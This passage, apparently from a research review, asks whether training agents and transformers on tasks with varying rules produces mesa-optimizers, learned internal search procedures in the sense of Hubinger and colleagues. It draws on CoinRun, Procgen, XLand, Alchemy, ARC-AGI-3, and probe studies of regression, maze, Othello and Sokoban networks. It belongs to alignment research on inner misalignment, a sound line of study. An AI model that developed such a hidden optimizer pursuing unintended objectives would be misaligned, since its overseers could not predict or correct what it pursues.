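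Success on new tasks doesn't identify the algorithm either, because different mechanisms can give the same predictions. When Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to weight all positions equally, the matching circuit could no longer form. Networks with large enough internal vectors still learned to generalize, by building a summary of the whole sequence and reading the probabilities from it. Similarly, a network that matches ridge regression might use a direct formula or run gradient descent internally. These experiments vary the number of tasks much as the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues varies N, but they don't measure search, so they can't test for the jump that the model allows.

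The simple grid game has only 81 rule sets, so training can easily include all of them. A policy that memorizes them all has solved the game completely, because there is no unseen rule set for it to fail on. In the version with interacting rules, a designer can draw a new rule set from 3.5 billion for almost every level. The policy then has little chance to memorize whole rule sets, and would gain little by replacing a general method with memorized solutions.

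## What happens when agents are trained in worlds whose rules vary?

The thresholds from prediction problems may not apply to agents in games. The best-controlled experiments with agents vary the layout of the levels but not the rules. They show how many training levels an agent needs before it stops relying on memorized ones. Experiments that change the rules bear more directly on mesa-optimization, but it is harder to tell what caused their results.

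### Thousands of layouts under one set of rules

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. (Later experiments moved the coin to find out which goal agents trained on the game had learned.) A program generates each level from a random seed, so the layout and obstacles differ between levels, but the controls and the reward stay the same.

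The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so the number of different levels varied while the total amount of play stayed the same. The agent with the unlimited supply saw about two million levels. If episodes were about equally long for all agents, the one with 100 levels played each level about 20,000 times.

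The table gives the percentage of levels that agents solved after training, for a basic three-layer image-processing network and for a deeper one.

| Training levels | Basic network, training levels | Basic network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
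| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Even agents trained on 100 levels learned something general, since they solved two-thirds of the new levels, compared with almost all of the levels they had trained on. The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to bring the gap between these two success rates below two percentage points, and the basic one needed about 16,000.

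By contrast, enlarging a small transformer in the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues raised the number of training tasks it needed to generalize. The basic CoinRun network did worse than the deeper one even with unlimited levels, so it may have been too weak to carry out a good general solution. Extra capacity can help a network both memorize and generalize, and which effect is larger seems to depend on how hard the general solution is to represent.

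Penalizing large weights and altering the images also helped agents that trained on 500 levels. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these measures, perhaps because an agent that keeps getting knocked off its path can't rely on a memorized sequence of moves.

Another of their games, RandomMazes, requires memory. The agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch of squares around it, so it has to discover the layout as it explores. With 16,000 training mazes, agents solved 99.2% of those mazes but only 87.5% of new ones. With 128,000, the gap nearly disappeared. This might mean that agents need more variety when they have to discover something during play, but the games differ in other ways too. Cobbe and colleagues also questioned whether the recurrent part of the network was well suited to the task.

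The same group later built Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted to small sets in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones.

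In many Procgen games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels improved agents' performance even on the levels they trained on. The earlier study found the same in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version of CoinRun with several coins. Its agents averaged 14.0 points on their training levels with 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600, and 16.0 with an unlimited supply. The researchers think that agents learn skills on easy levels that help with hard ones, and that a larger set gives them more chances to do this. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, more variety always lowers performance because no stored response is useful in two instances. That assumption fails for levels that share their rules, because they have so much in common.

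Procgen also includes a test of what an agent learns without variety. The researchers trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. Each episode began at the first level, and the agent advanced by completing levels. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

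These experiments do not show agents planning or adapting within a level. Procgen's games require little memory by design, and success depends mainly on recognizing important objects and reacting to them. An agent can therefore generalize to unlimited new layouts using heuristics alone, if those heuristics respond to the right features of the screen.

### Worlds with changing goals and hidden recipes

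*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a 3D environment that varies much more than the layout. An XLand task combines a game, a world and a set of co-players. The games range from fully competitive to fully cooperative, so what earns reward changes from task to task. Each game can take place in a huge number of worlds with different physical obstacles. Because the terrain and the other players change too, good performance across XLand doesn't show how much the variety of games contributed. And if the agent can see its goal from the start, it doesn't need to adapt to perform well, just as a player of the grid game can look up the rules if there is a printed legend.

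DeepMind's next version, XLand 2.0, also varies the effects of actions. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes its new "production rules", which determine what happens when objects come together. Each game can have several such rules, and the player may see all, some, or none of them, depending on the task. A task can last for several trials, and the agent keeps its memory when the environment resets between them, as in *RL²*.

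One of the paper's example tasks is called "Wrong Pair Disappears". In a simpler game like it, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the room contains only a ball, a pyramid and a disc. One pair of these objects turns into a black cube when they touch. If either of the other two pairs touches, both objects vanish and the goal becomes impossible for the rest of the trial. The agent doesn't know which pair makes the cube.

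This is the two-lever problem with three options instead of two. Over five trials, a policy without memory succeeds about 1.7 times on average, while one that repeats a pair that worked and drops a pair that failed averages four successes. An agent that improves from trial to trial in such a task has adapted, but it may not have planned anything.

Planning becomes more useful if rules form chains. For example, the ball and the pyramid might make a cone, and the cone and the disc might make the cube, while the pyramid and the disc destroy each other. An agent that has discovered each rule separately could work backwards from the cube and get the order right the first time, whereas an agent that only repeats whole sequences that have worked before would have to find the right one by trial and error. A researcher would have to tell them apart by looking at the first attempt that requires a new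 combination of known rules, because either agent could produce a rising average across trials.

The 2023 paper trained an agent with memory, the Adaptive Agent, by meta-reinforcement learning on tasks from XLand 2.0. Its title describes adaptation on a human timescale, which is a claim about learning within a level, not about search. The training combined a vast range of rules with repeated trials and a memory that lasted through them, so the agent's success alone doesn't show how much the range of rules contributed. Isolating that contribution would require training agents for the same number of steps on smaller or larger sets of rules, as Cobbe and colleagues did with layouts.

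*XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) reduces the compute such experiments need by moving them to a two-dimensional grid that runs efficiently on modern hardware. It builds on MiniGrid, an earlier collection of grid worlds in which the goal sometimes changes but the effects of actions never do. In XLand-MiniGrid, a rule is a function that changes the grid deterministically when a condition holds, such as two particular objects lying on neighboring squares. A goal checks a condition in the same way but does not change the grid.

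The program stores every rule and goal as a short list of numbers, one for the type of rule and the rest for the objects involved, so it can swap in new rules whenever a level resets. A researcher could then keep the layouts and the number of training steps constant and change only the number of rule sets, or compare rules that act separately with rules that form chains. That would test the toy model's prediction about interacting rules much more directly than comparing unrelated games.

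### A chemistry that strong agents failed to learn

Changing the rules doesn't guarantee that agents learn to discover them. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) introduced a 3D video game in which players use potions to transform stones into more valuable ones. A hidden "chemistry", redrawn for every episode, determines what each potion does. A good player has to experiment to infer the chemistry, then choose a sequence of potions that exploits it.

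*A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the symbolic version of the game, which omits the 3D graphics. Each stone has three visible features and a reward, and each potion has a color. An episode consists of ten trials of 20 steps. The chemistry stays the same throughout the episode, but each trial has a new set of stones and potions.

Those new sets make Alchemy a stricter test than the game with the ball, the pyramid and the disc, where an agent could find a successful action and repeat it. In Alchemy, a sequence of potions that improved one stone may be useless or unavailable in the next trial, so the agent has to remember what the potions do instead of which actions worked. The possible chemistries are also constrained, so an agent that has learned the constraints can infer more from each experiment.

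Wang and colleagues tested two powerful reinforcement learning agents on the game and analyzed one of them in depth. They concluded that the results showed "a frank and specific failure of meta-learning". By their account, the agents were weak at working out the rules of a new episode and using them, which is the ability that the changing chemistry should have taught them.

Alchemy therefore shows that varying the rules isn't always enough to produce a policy that learns within a level. A network might still be able to represent such a policy, and more training might have produced one. The networks that never explored in Lange and Sprekeler's bandit suggest one possible cause. Using a potion to learn its effect brings little immediate benefit, and what the agent learns helps only if it can already use the chemistry to improve later stones. Until it can, it gains nothing from experimenting,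 so it may never collect the knowledge it needs to practise that skill.

The 2022 paper instead pairs a transformer with a programmer-supplied tree search for the symbolic version of Alchemy. Success would show that planning is useful in Alchemy, but not that reinforcement learning can find planning on its own.

The Alchemy and Adaptive Agent studies differed in their games and agents as well as in their range of rules. Any of these differences could explain why one agent adapted and the others did not, so the comparison doesn't show that a large enough range of rules eventually overcomes this failure.

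### Learning from experience in an unfamiliar task

More recent research studies transformers, including language models, that take a record of past play as part of their input. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) compares a meta-trained transformer with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. Both received the same record of experience in a new task. The Q-learning agents trained on this record, whereas the transformer only read it as context.

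The researchers started each agent from a place that appeared in the record, at least six steps from the goal. The transformer did substantially better than two Q-learning agents, one that stored its estimates in a table and one that used a neural network. It also found shortcuts to the reward. When it started from a place missing from the record, it still did better than both.

The transformer adapts to a new task without changing its weights. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of varied training from the effect of more training, because the transformer had already learned from many related tasks and the Q-learning agents had not. The researchers say they expected a large gap for this reason. They attribute the transformer's advantage to what it had learned about this family of tasks. They think its success from unrecorded places probably came from a learned preference for some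 actions over others. The agents didn't gather the record themselves, so this part of the study doesn't test exploration.

The shortcuts suggest planning, since an agent that only replayed recorded routes wouldn't find them. But they could also come from a simpler heuristic, such as moving in the general direction of the goal. Deciding between these explanations requires looking inside the network.

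*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies meta-reinforcement learning to language models. Its method, ORBIT, has the model play several episodes of one game in a row, as in *RL²*, and rewards it for its normalized total over all of them. The model trains on games including Minesweeper and Blackjack and is tested on different ones, such as Mastermind and Maze.

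This is a bigger jump than from old XLand tasks to new ones. The games differ in how they work, what the player sees and what counts as good play, and the researchers argue that no fixed strategy would transfer well between them. A model that improves from episode to episode in an unseen game has therefore adapted in some way, but it may not have had to discover everything by playing. Language models are usually trained on a lot of text about popular games, so a model could recognize Mastermind and recall advice about it even if ORBIT never trained the model on that game.

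The study uses 512 instances of every training game and 256 of every test game, so adding another training game would also add 512 instances. To separate the effect of more games from the effect of more instances, a researcher would have to keep the total number of instances fixed, for example by comparing two games of 512 instances each with eight games of 128 each, for the same amount of training. Kwon and colleagues' distinction between more tasks and more kinds of task suggests that the results could differ considerably.

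### Games that come without instructions

The best-known current test of whether a player can discover unstated rules is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Its turn-based puzzle games have no instructions and no stated goal. The player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and then win. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 environments, while every leading AI model scored below 1% at launch.

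The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level that a model completes, it receives

min(1, (h/a)²)

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1% for that level. Thinking between actions is free. Later levels count for more, because they require a deeper understanding of the game.

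A score of 62.7% could therefore mean that a model solved every level with about 26% more actions than the person, or that it matched the person on some levels and failed the rest. The formula penalizes players for trying everything, so a high score requires a model to learn the rules from relatively few experiments.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information it retains. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives models from different companies the same basic setup. In this setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. A Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

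| Model | Date (2026) | ARC Prize's common harness | Harness that retains reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

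The launch figure comes from Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a short news report on results the foundation released on December 4. The figures in the third column are the ones to use for comparing models.

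The difference between the last two columns shows how much memory matters when the weights stay the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained.

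GPT-6 Astra's results fit the same explanation. With the Standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% across the same range of effort levels. More reasoning seems to make up for some, but not all, of the information the model loses. The extra reasoning also cut the cost of the Standard test from about $48,000 to about $26,000, because the model needed fewer actions.

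These results are strong evidence of adaptation, since a model can't get a near-perfect score without finding out how unfamiliar games work. They also include some evidence of planning. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the situation and planning its actions. At least part of that work happens in text that the model writes and then reads, so the report isn't direct evidence of a search inside the network. Much of the 2019 discussion, by contrast, concerned systems that had to choose each action in a single pass or with a small hidden state.

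None of this shows that training on varied rules caused the improvement. ARC-AGI-3 tests finished models, which differ in size, training data, reasoning methods and much else, and their developers don't publish enough to separate these factors. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public. Anthropic hasn't explained the jump in the model's score. It could have trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles and rewarded it for exploring and discovering rules, which would be close to training on varied rules, but this hasn't been confirmed.

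Results on a private benchmark called Witness give some reason to suspect that part of the gain was narrow. Its creator, Guanghan Ning, found that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre of puzzle, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

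A player that knows the hidden rules before its first move must have recognized them from the opening screen, because it has had no chance to experiment. This is efficient if new games resemble old ones, and it would raise a score that rewards using few actions. But it relies on stored knowledge of which rules usually go with which kinds of screen, which can mislead the player when a familiar-looking game has unfamiliar rules.

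## What algorithm runs inside the trained network?

A policy that adapts or takes shortcuts may also be planning. Researchers check for this by examining the network's activations, which are the numbers its units pass to one another as it runs.

### Reading a variable, then changing it

Suppose a researcher suspects that a policy for the grid game records in its hidden state that red tiles are deadly. Researchers usually check this with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations. They fit the weights so that the sum separates levels where the policy has seen red tiles kill from levels where it hasn't, then test the probe on new levels. If the probe still separates them, the activations contain the information.

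The policy might not use that information, since even the untrained networks of Mikulik and colleagues carried traces of their past inputs. The researcher therefore also has to change the variable. In a level where red is safe, she shifts the hidden state in the probe's direction until the probe reads "deadly". If the policy starts to walk around red tiles, the variable affects its actions. She also tests a shift of the same size in an unrelated direction. If that has the same effect, the first shift may only have disrupted the network.

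Passing this test doesn't show which algorithm the network runs. A policy that avoids deadly tiles by reflex would pass, and so would one that simulates routes and rejects those that end in death. Evidence of search has to include intermediate results, such as candidate routes and a measure of how good each one is. Changing that measure should also change which route the policy takes.

### A gradient step inside an attention layer

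The most detailed account of an algorithm that learns within a level comes from work on regression. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent on the examples in its input.

A transformer represents each piece of its input as a list of numbers, called a token. An attention layer computes a key, a value and a query from each token. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query with all the keys and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. Standard transformers pass the match scores through a function called softmax, which makes them all positive with a sum of 1. The researchers left softmax out, so in their "linear" attention the weight is the key multiplied by the query.

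Suppose each task has a hidden number w, and the answer to an input x is y = wx. The network sees two examples, x = 1 with y = 3 and x = 2 with y = 6, and has to give the answer for x = 4. The loss over N examples is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

and one gradient step from w = 0 with step size η gives w = (η/N) Σ xᵢyᵢ. With η = 0.2, this is 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5. The prediction for x = 4 is then 6, halfway to the correct answer of 12.

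An attention layer can reach the same prediction without calculating w, by computing the same sum in a different order. The keys are the examples' inputs, the values are their answers, and the query is the new input, 4. Each example contributes key × query × value, which is 1 × 4 × 3 = 12 for the first and 2 × 4 × 6 = 48 for the second. Multiplying the total by η/N = 0.1 gives 6.

A second layer can take another gradient step. While the first layer updates the prediction, it also subtracts from each example's answer the part that w = 1.5 explains, which leaves 1.5 and 3. The second layer repeats the calculation with these remainders and adds 0.1 × (4 × 1.5 + 8 × 3) = 3, bringing the prediction to 9. Two ordinary gradient steps give w = 2.25 and the same prediction. The transformer's own weights stay fixed, and w exists only implicitly, in the changes to the tokens.

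A single layer that starts from w = 0 outputs a sum of the known answers, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new input. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, and calling it "gradient descent" may overstate what the layer does. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are equivalent in this case, but they argue that kernel smoothing poorly describes deeper networks, in which each layer works on the errors that the previous one left.

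### What training found

Suitable weights can exist without training finding them. The researchers trained transformers on tasks with ten examples, each with an input of ten numbers, and drew new tasks at every training step. A single linear attention layer reached the same error as one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the hand-built ones so closely that averaging the two sets left the error unchanged.

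The trained layer also failed where gradient descent fails. A step size that suits one range of inputs is too large for bigger ones. If the inputs and answers in the example were ten times larger, the first step would move w from 0 to 150, although the right value is still 3. When the researchers moved the inputs outside the training range, the layer's error rose along with that of gradient descent. The error of a network that solved for w exactly would not have risen.

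Transformers with two and five layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, so the error falls more evenly across directions. The match was looser for the five-layer network, because averaging its weights with the hand-built ones increased the error. With softmax restored, a single attention layer could no longer match a gradient step, although two attention heads (parts of a layer that work in parallel) can roughly cancel softmax's distortion.

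These networks trained on ready-made pairs of inputs and answers. Language models instead learn to predict the next element of a sequence, and von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to that setting. In their simplest sequences, each element is a vector s, and the next one is Ws plus noise. The matrix W stays fixed within a sequence, and the researchers drew a new one for every sequence, so it has the same role as the hidden rules of a level. A network cannot reach the lowest possible loss by memorizing one W. The hypothesis is that it fits a matrix Φ of its own to the sequence so far, by reducing

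L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sₖ₊₁ − Φsₖ‖²

and then uses Φ to predict the next vector.

To do this, the network needs to pair each vector with the one that followed it. Probes showed that the first layer does the pairing, since they could recover the previous vector almost perfectly from the current token. In later layers, probes recovered the next vector more and more accurately, as expected if each layer improved the fit. Standard transformers with three and seven layers also reduced their errors over a sequence almost exactly as three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm did. The researchers had tuned the algorithm for its best performance, not to imitate the networks.

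The evidence is strongest for the single linear layer, because researchers can compare its trained weights directly with those of a known algorithm. The evidence is also good for six-layer linear networks, because a formula with 16 adjustable numbers per attention head, instead of 3,200, described them almost perfectly. For standard transformers, the evidence comes mainly from probes and from errors that match those of the proposed algorithm, and a different algorithm that improved at the same rate might pass those tests too.

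Both papers call the inner procedure mesa-optimization, Hubinger and colleagues' term, because training produced it and nobody programmed it. It is less clear whether the procedure meets that term's definition, because its objective is a prediction error and it adjusts the parameters of a small model instead of comparing actions.

The 2023 paper also introduces a "mesa-layer", an attention layer that finds the best-fitting Φ exactly at every point in the sequence (with a penalty on large values). In the researchers' construction, stacked linear attention layers only approach that solution as more are added. A two-layer network with one mesa-layer did better than all the standard transformers in the study, though deeper ones came closer. MesaNet, a language-model architecture presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, builds on this layer.

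MesaNet's designers wrote the procedure that solves the fitting problem, just as programmers wrote the tree search in the 2012 algorithm by Guez, Silver and Dayan. So MesaNet is not evidence that training produces optimizers, despite its name. Training does determine the keys and values that go into the procedure, and therefore which fitting problem the layer solves.

### From regression to language models

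Results from these networks may not carry over to large language models. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish the claim that some transformer weights make learning from examples equivalent to gradient descent from the claim that this happens in any transformer trained on ordinary text. The regression results support the first claim, but those networks trained only on sequences of solved problems from one family, whereas a language model trains on text of every kind. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) similarly objects that the theory relies on linear attention and on tokens that already contain both input and answer.

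Shen and colleagues also point out that the hand-built key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at the size of LLaMA, a family of language models, while LLaMA's real matrices are far denser. This difference matters less than it seems to, because only the product of the two matrices affects the result, and applying the same rotation to both makes them much denser without changing that product. The factor η/N is a harder problem because it depends on the number of examples. A language model has to handle any number of examples, and the construction doesn't explain how it would adjust the factor.

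The order of the examples matters too. Gradient descent on an average loss gives the same result in any order, but shuffling eight labeled news articles in the input of a seven-billion-weight LLaMA model changed its output probabilities. This is evidence against the model running gradient descent on all the examples at once, though a procedure that takes them one at a time could depend on their order.

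A bolder claim is that a language model responds to examples in its input as if it had itself been fine-tuned on them. Earlier work had supported this by comparing how input examples and fine-tuning change the outputs of the model's attention layers. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found that untrained networks, which can't learn from input examples, had similarity scores at least as high as a trained network's on four of five tasks. They also showed that the earlier similarity measure can give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25, higher than the trained model's average of 0.19.

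Another mismatch is that in fine-tuning, the change to an early layer depends on gradients from later layers, while a network processing its input only passes information forward. Deutch and colleagues note that their criticism doesn't apply to the regression results, where the gradient belongs to a small model implicit in the attention layer rather than to the whole transformer.

Language models may learn from examples mainly by copying. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that set the outputs of all such heads to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, and a model with three billion did much worse. Removing the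 same number of other heads made little difference. This shows that the models depend on induction heads, but the heads could be part of many different calculations. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may themselves be a special case of gradient descent.

Von Oswald and colleagues argue against copying as the algorithm for their own tasks. Copying from the most similar earlier vector works badly when vectors have many dimensions, because close matches are rare. Fitting a linear model is much less affected.

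The overview *Context Collapse* (2026) lists both Bayesian inference and gradient descent as explanations of in-context learning. The two explanations can both be correct. For example, in linear regression with normally distributed noise and weights, the Bayesian answer is ridge regression, and gradient descent is one way to compute it.

### Learning a maze without planning a route

The transformer in *From Memories to Maps* is a better case than a regression network for studying how a policy turns what it has learned into a move, because a regression network doesn't choose actions. The transformer beat Q-learning in new environments and found shortcuts. It has three layers and receives a record of exploration followed by a starting location. It was trained by supervised learning to output the best action from that location.

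The researchers used two kinds of environment, 5 × 5 grids and mazes that branch like a family tree. In each new environment, the reward was in a different place and a new random list of ten numbers represented each location. The network had to work out from the record how the locations were connected. In the grids, moves had the same effects every time.

In more than 60% of tests in the grids, the network took a shorter path than the one in the record, compared with 2% for random moves. By the second layer, probes could read off the location's coordinates to within about one square, along with the direction of the goal. Performance dropped when the researchers hid memories of squares near the starting location or the goal from the second layer, but hiding memories of the squares in between made no difference. The researchers conclude that the network lays the locations out on an internal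 map, computes the angle to the goal, and moves in that direction. An open grid has no walls, so this heuristic finds shortcuts without planning.

It would fail in a branching maze, where the way to a nearby goal may lead back through the root. The test maze has 127 locations, and moving to a child location is right only at the six that lead from the root to the reward. Everywhere else, the player has either taken a wrong branch and has to go back or has already arrived. The network seems to mark memories that belong to the path from the root to the reward. If its current location has a mark, it takes the correct branch from the marked memory. Otherwise, it moves back towards the root. When the researchers let the last layer use only memories of the current location, the layer's output didn't change.

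The researchers compared this strategy with the two standard families of reinforcement learning methods. Model-free methods store an estimate of future reward for each situation. In the mazes, probes found such an estimate only within two or three steps of the reward, too close to guide most of the journey. Probes also found one in the grid network, but it matched straight-line distance to the goal better than the number of moves, so it may be a by-product of the map. Model-based methods plan a path through intermediate locations, but the network could choose an action without using its memories of those locations. The researchers conclude that its strategy belongs to neither family.

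For the mazes, that conclusion depends on when planning has to happen. The marks appear before the network uses the starting location. They spread as the network joins remembered steps together, which resembles working backwards from the goal in advance and saving the result. But this process doesn't rank alternatives, and the mazes are trees, with only one direct route between any two places. A maze with loops would better test whether the network compares routes. The analysis also covered only the best of five trained networks, and training on correct actions may favor different strategies from training on reward alone.

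### One network, two sets of rules

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) does change the effects of actions. In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on a board, and a piece that traps a line of the opponent's pieces flips them to the player's color. In the NoMidFlip variant, only the two outermost pieces of a trapped line flip. In the DelFlank variant, trapped pieces disappear, and a player can place a piece next to any of their own.

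The researchers trained eight-layer transformers on sequences of random legal moves from two of these games, mixed in equal parts. Each network received only the moves, without the board or the name of the game, and learned to predict the next one. Many sequences are legal in both games but produce different boards, so the network has to infer which rules apply.

Even a move that is legal in both games can be evidence of which one is being played. If one game allows five moves and the other allows ten, a random player is twice as likely to choose any particular shared move in the first game. Ten such moves in a row would make the odds more than 1,000 to 1 in favor of the first game.

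The network represents the boards of the two games in largely the same way, rather than using a separate sub-network for each. A probe fitted to read the board in standard Othello provided directions for altering the network's representation of the board in a variant. Altering it this way changed the predicted moves almost as effectively as using the variant's own probe.

A small circuit in the middle of the network distinguishes standard Othello from NoMidFlip. Part of the fourth layer produces a signal for squares where the two games differ, and one attention head in the fifth passes it on. From the fifth layer onwards, probes could estimate how likely each game was with about 90% accuracy.

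To test the circuit, the researchers shifted its activations on sequences that were still legal in both games. They measured how the network divided its probability between moves legal only in standard Othello and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. The standard Othello moves received 48% of this probability without intervention, 68% when the circuit was shifted towards standard Othello, and 1% when it was shifted towards NoMidFlip. Shifting the next most influential head in the fifth layer in the same way had no effect. The circuit therefore helps determine which rules the network applies, although the uneven effect suggests that other parts matter too.

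With DelFlank, tracking both games is much less useful. The researchers estimate that only about 19,500 of 20 million DelFlank sequences are still legal in both games at move 5, and about 19 at move 10. On the rare sequences that stay ambiguous for longer, probes in the fifth layer read the standard board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Shifting the second layer towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%, while shifting the fifth had essentially no effect on the predicted moves. The network seems to represent mainly one game from early on and largely stop tracking the other board.

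This network clearly identifies the rules and then specializes its responses. But it selects between two rule sets that training has already stored in its weights, as the memorizing predictors in the regression experiments select among stored tasks. The study doesn't test whether the network could work out a third rule set. Searching for good moves also wouldn't improve the network's predictions, since the training sequences are random and any legal move is an acceptable prediction.

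### Plans in a game whose rules never change

The best evidence of internal planning comes from Sokoban, where the policy doesn't have to work out the rules. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed belongs to a family that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). These networks run several rounds of recurrent computation before each move, but have no built-in game simulator or search.

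Guez and colleagues found that their network solved more levels if it had to wait a few steps before its first move. The board doesn't change during the wait, so a policy that only looked up a reaction wouldn't benefit. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* confirmed the effect and found that the network had learned to sometimes pace in cycles in difficult positions, which leaves the board unchanged but allows more rounds of computation before the next push.

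If an agent benefits from waiting, that suggests it is calculating something but doesn't show what. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues used probes to look for a plan. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions trace the route the agent is about to follow. When the researchers wrote a different route into the network's activations, the agent tended to take it, even though a shorter one was available. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation.

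Taufeeque and colleagues added the intermediate steps to this account, including the competition between routes. No study of the regression, maze or Othello networks found a comparable competition between possible courses of action. Those networks adapt to their input sequence, and they can do so just by fitting a model, reading a direction off a map or selecting a stored set of rules.

Planning can therefore emerge without rule variety. This is compatible with the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, which counts instances that need different policies, regardless of what makes them different. Sokoban's rules stay the same across levels, but training can still reward planning because the layouts vary widely and a careless push can make a level unsolvable.

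## Is a policy that learns within a level a mesa-optimizer, and what would it pursue?

Researchers disagree about whether a policy that adapts to hidden rules but shows no clear sign of search is a mesa-optimizer. The disagreement is partly about how to define the term, but it also affects what to expect from such a policy on levels unlike those it trained on.

### Does meta-reinforcement learning count?

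Hubinger and colleagues called meta-learning the existing research closest to producing mesa-optimizers, but they did not say it had produced any. They give as an example the work of Wang and colleagues, who, by their account, claimed to have a network with its own optimization procedure. The argument they attribute to Wang and colleagues is that a network that handles very varied environments without retraining must contain its own learning procedure. That does not show that the network contains an optimizer, because a learning procedure can be as simple as "repeat after a win, switch after a loss".

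Adam Scholl went further in a 2020 online post about an interview with Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind neuroscientist whose group had trained such networks. Botvinick described a second learning algorithm that emerges whenever a network with memory is trained by reinforcement learning on similar tasks. In one experiment, the reward odds on two arms alternated between stable and volatile periods. With its weights frozen, the network learned faster in volatile periods and more slowly in stable ones, as people do. Scholl considered this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization.

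Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that the result follows from basic theory. When a policy can't see everything that matters, the best policy has to depend on its history, so good training will produce one that does. He considered the result almost no evidence that the weights contain a search algorithm. Hubinger also thought it revealed nothing about the network's internal structure.

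Another commenter suggested that the policy might be as simple as choosing, nine times out of ten, the image that has brought the most reward over the last ten steps, and otherwise choosing at random. This rule never predicts an action's consequences. Someone else answered that the trained networks do more than repeat recently rewarded choices, because their hidden states track the statistics that a Bayes-optimal player needs. Mikulik and colleagues' results support that answer for small bandit problems, but tracking those statistics doesn't require search. Even the changing learning rate could come from a stored response, such as giving new results more weight after a run of surprises.

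### Search, control and learning

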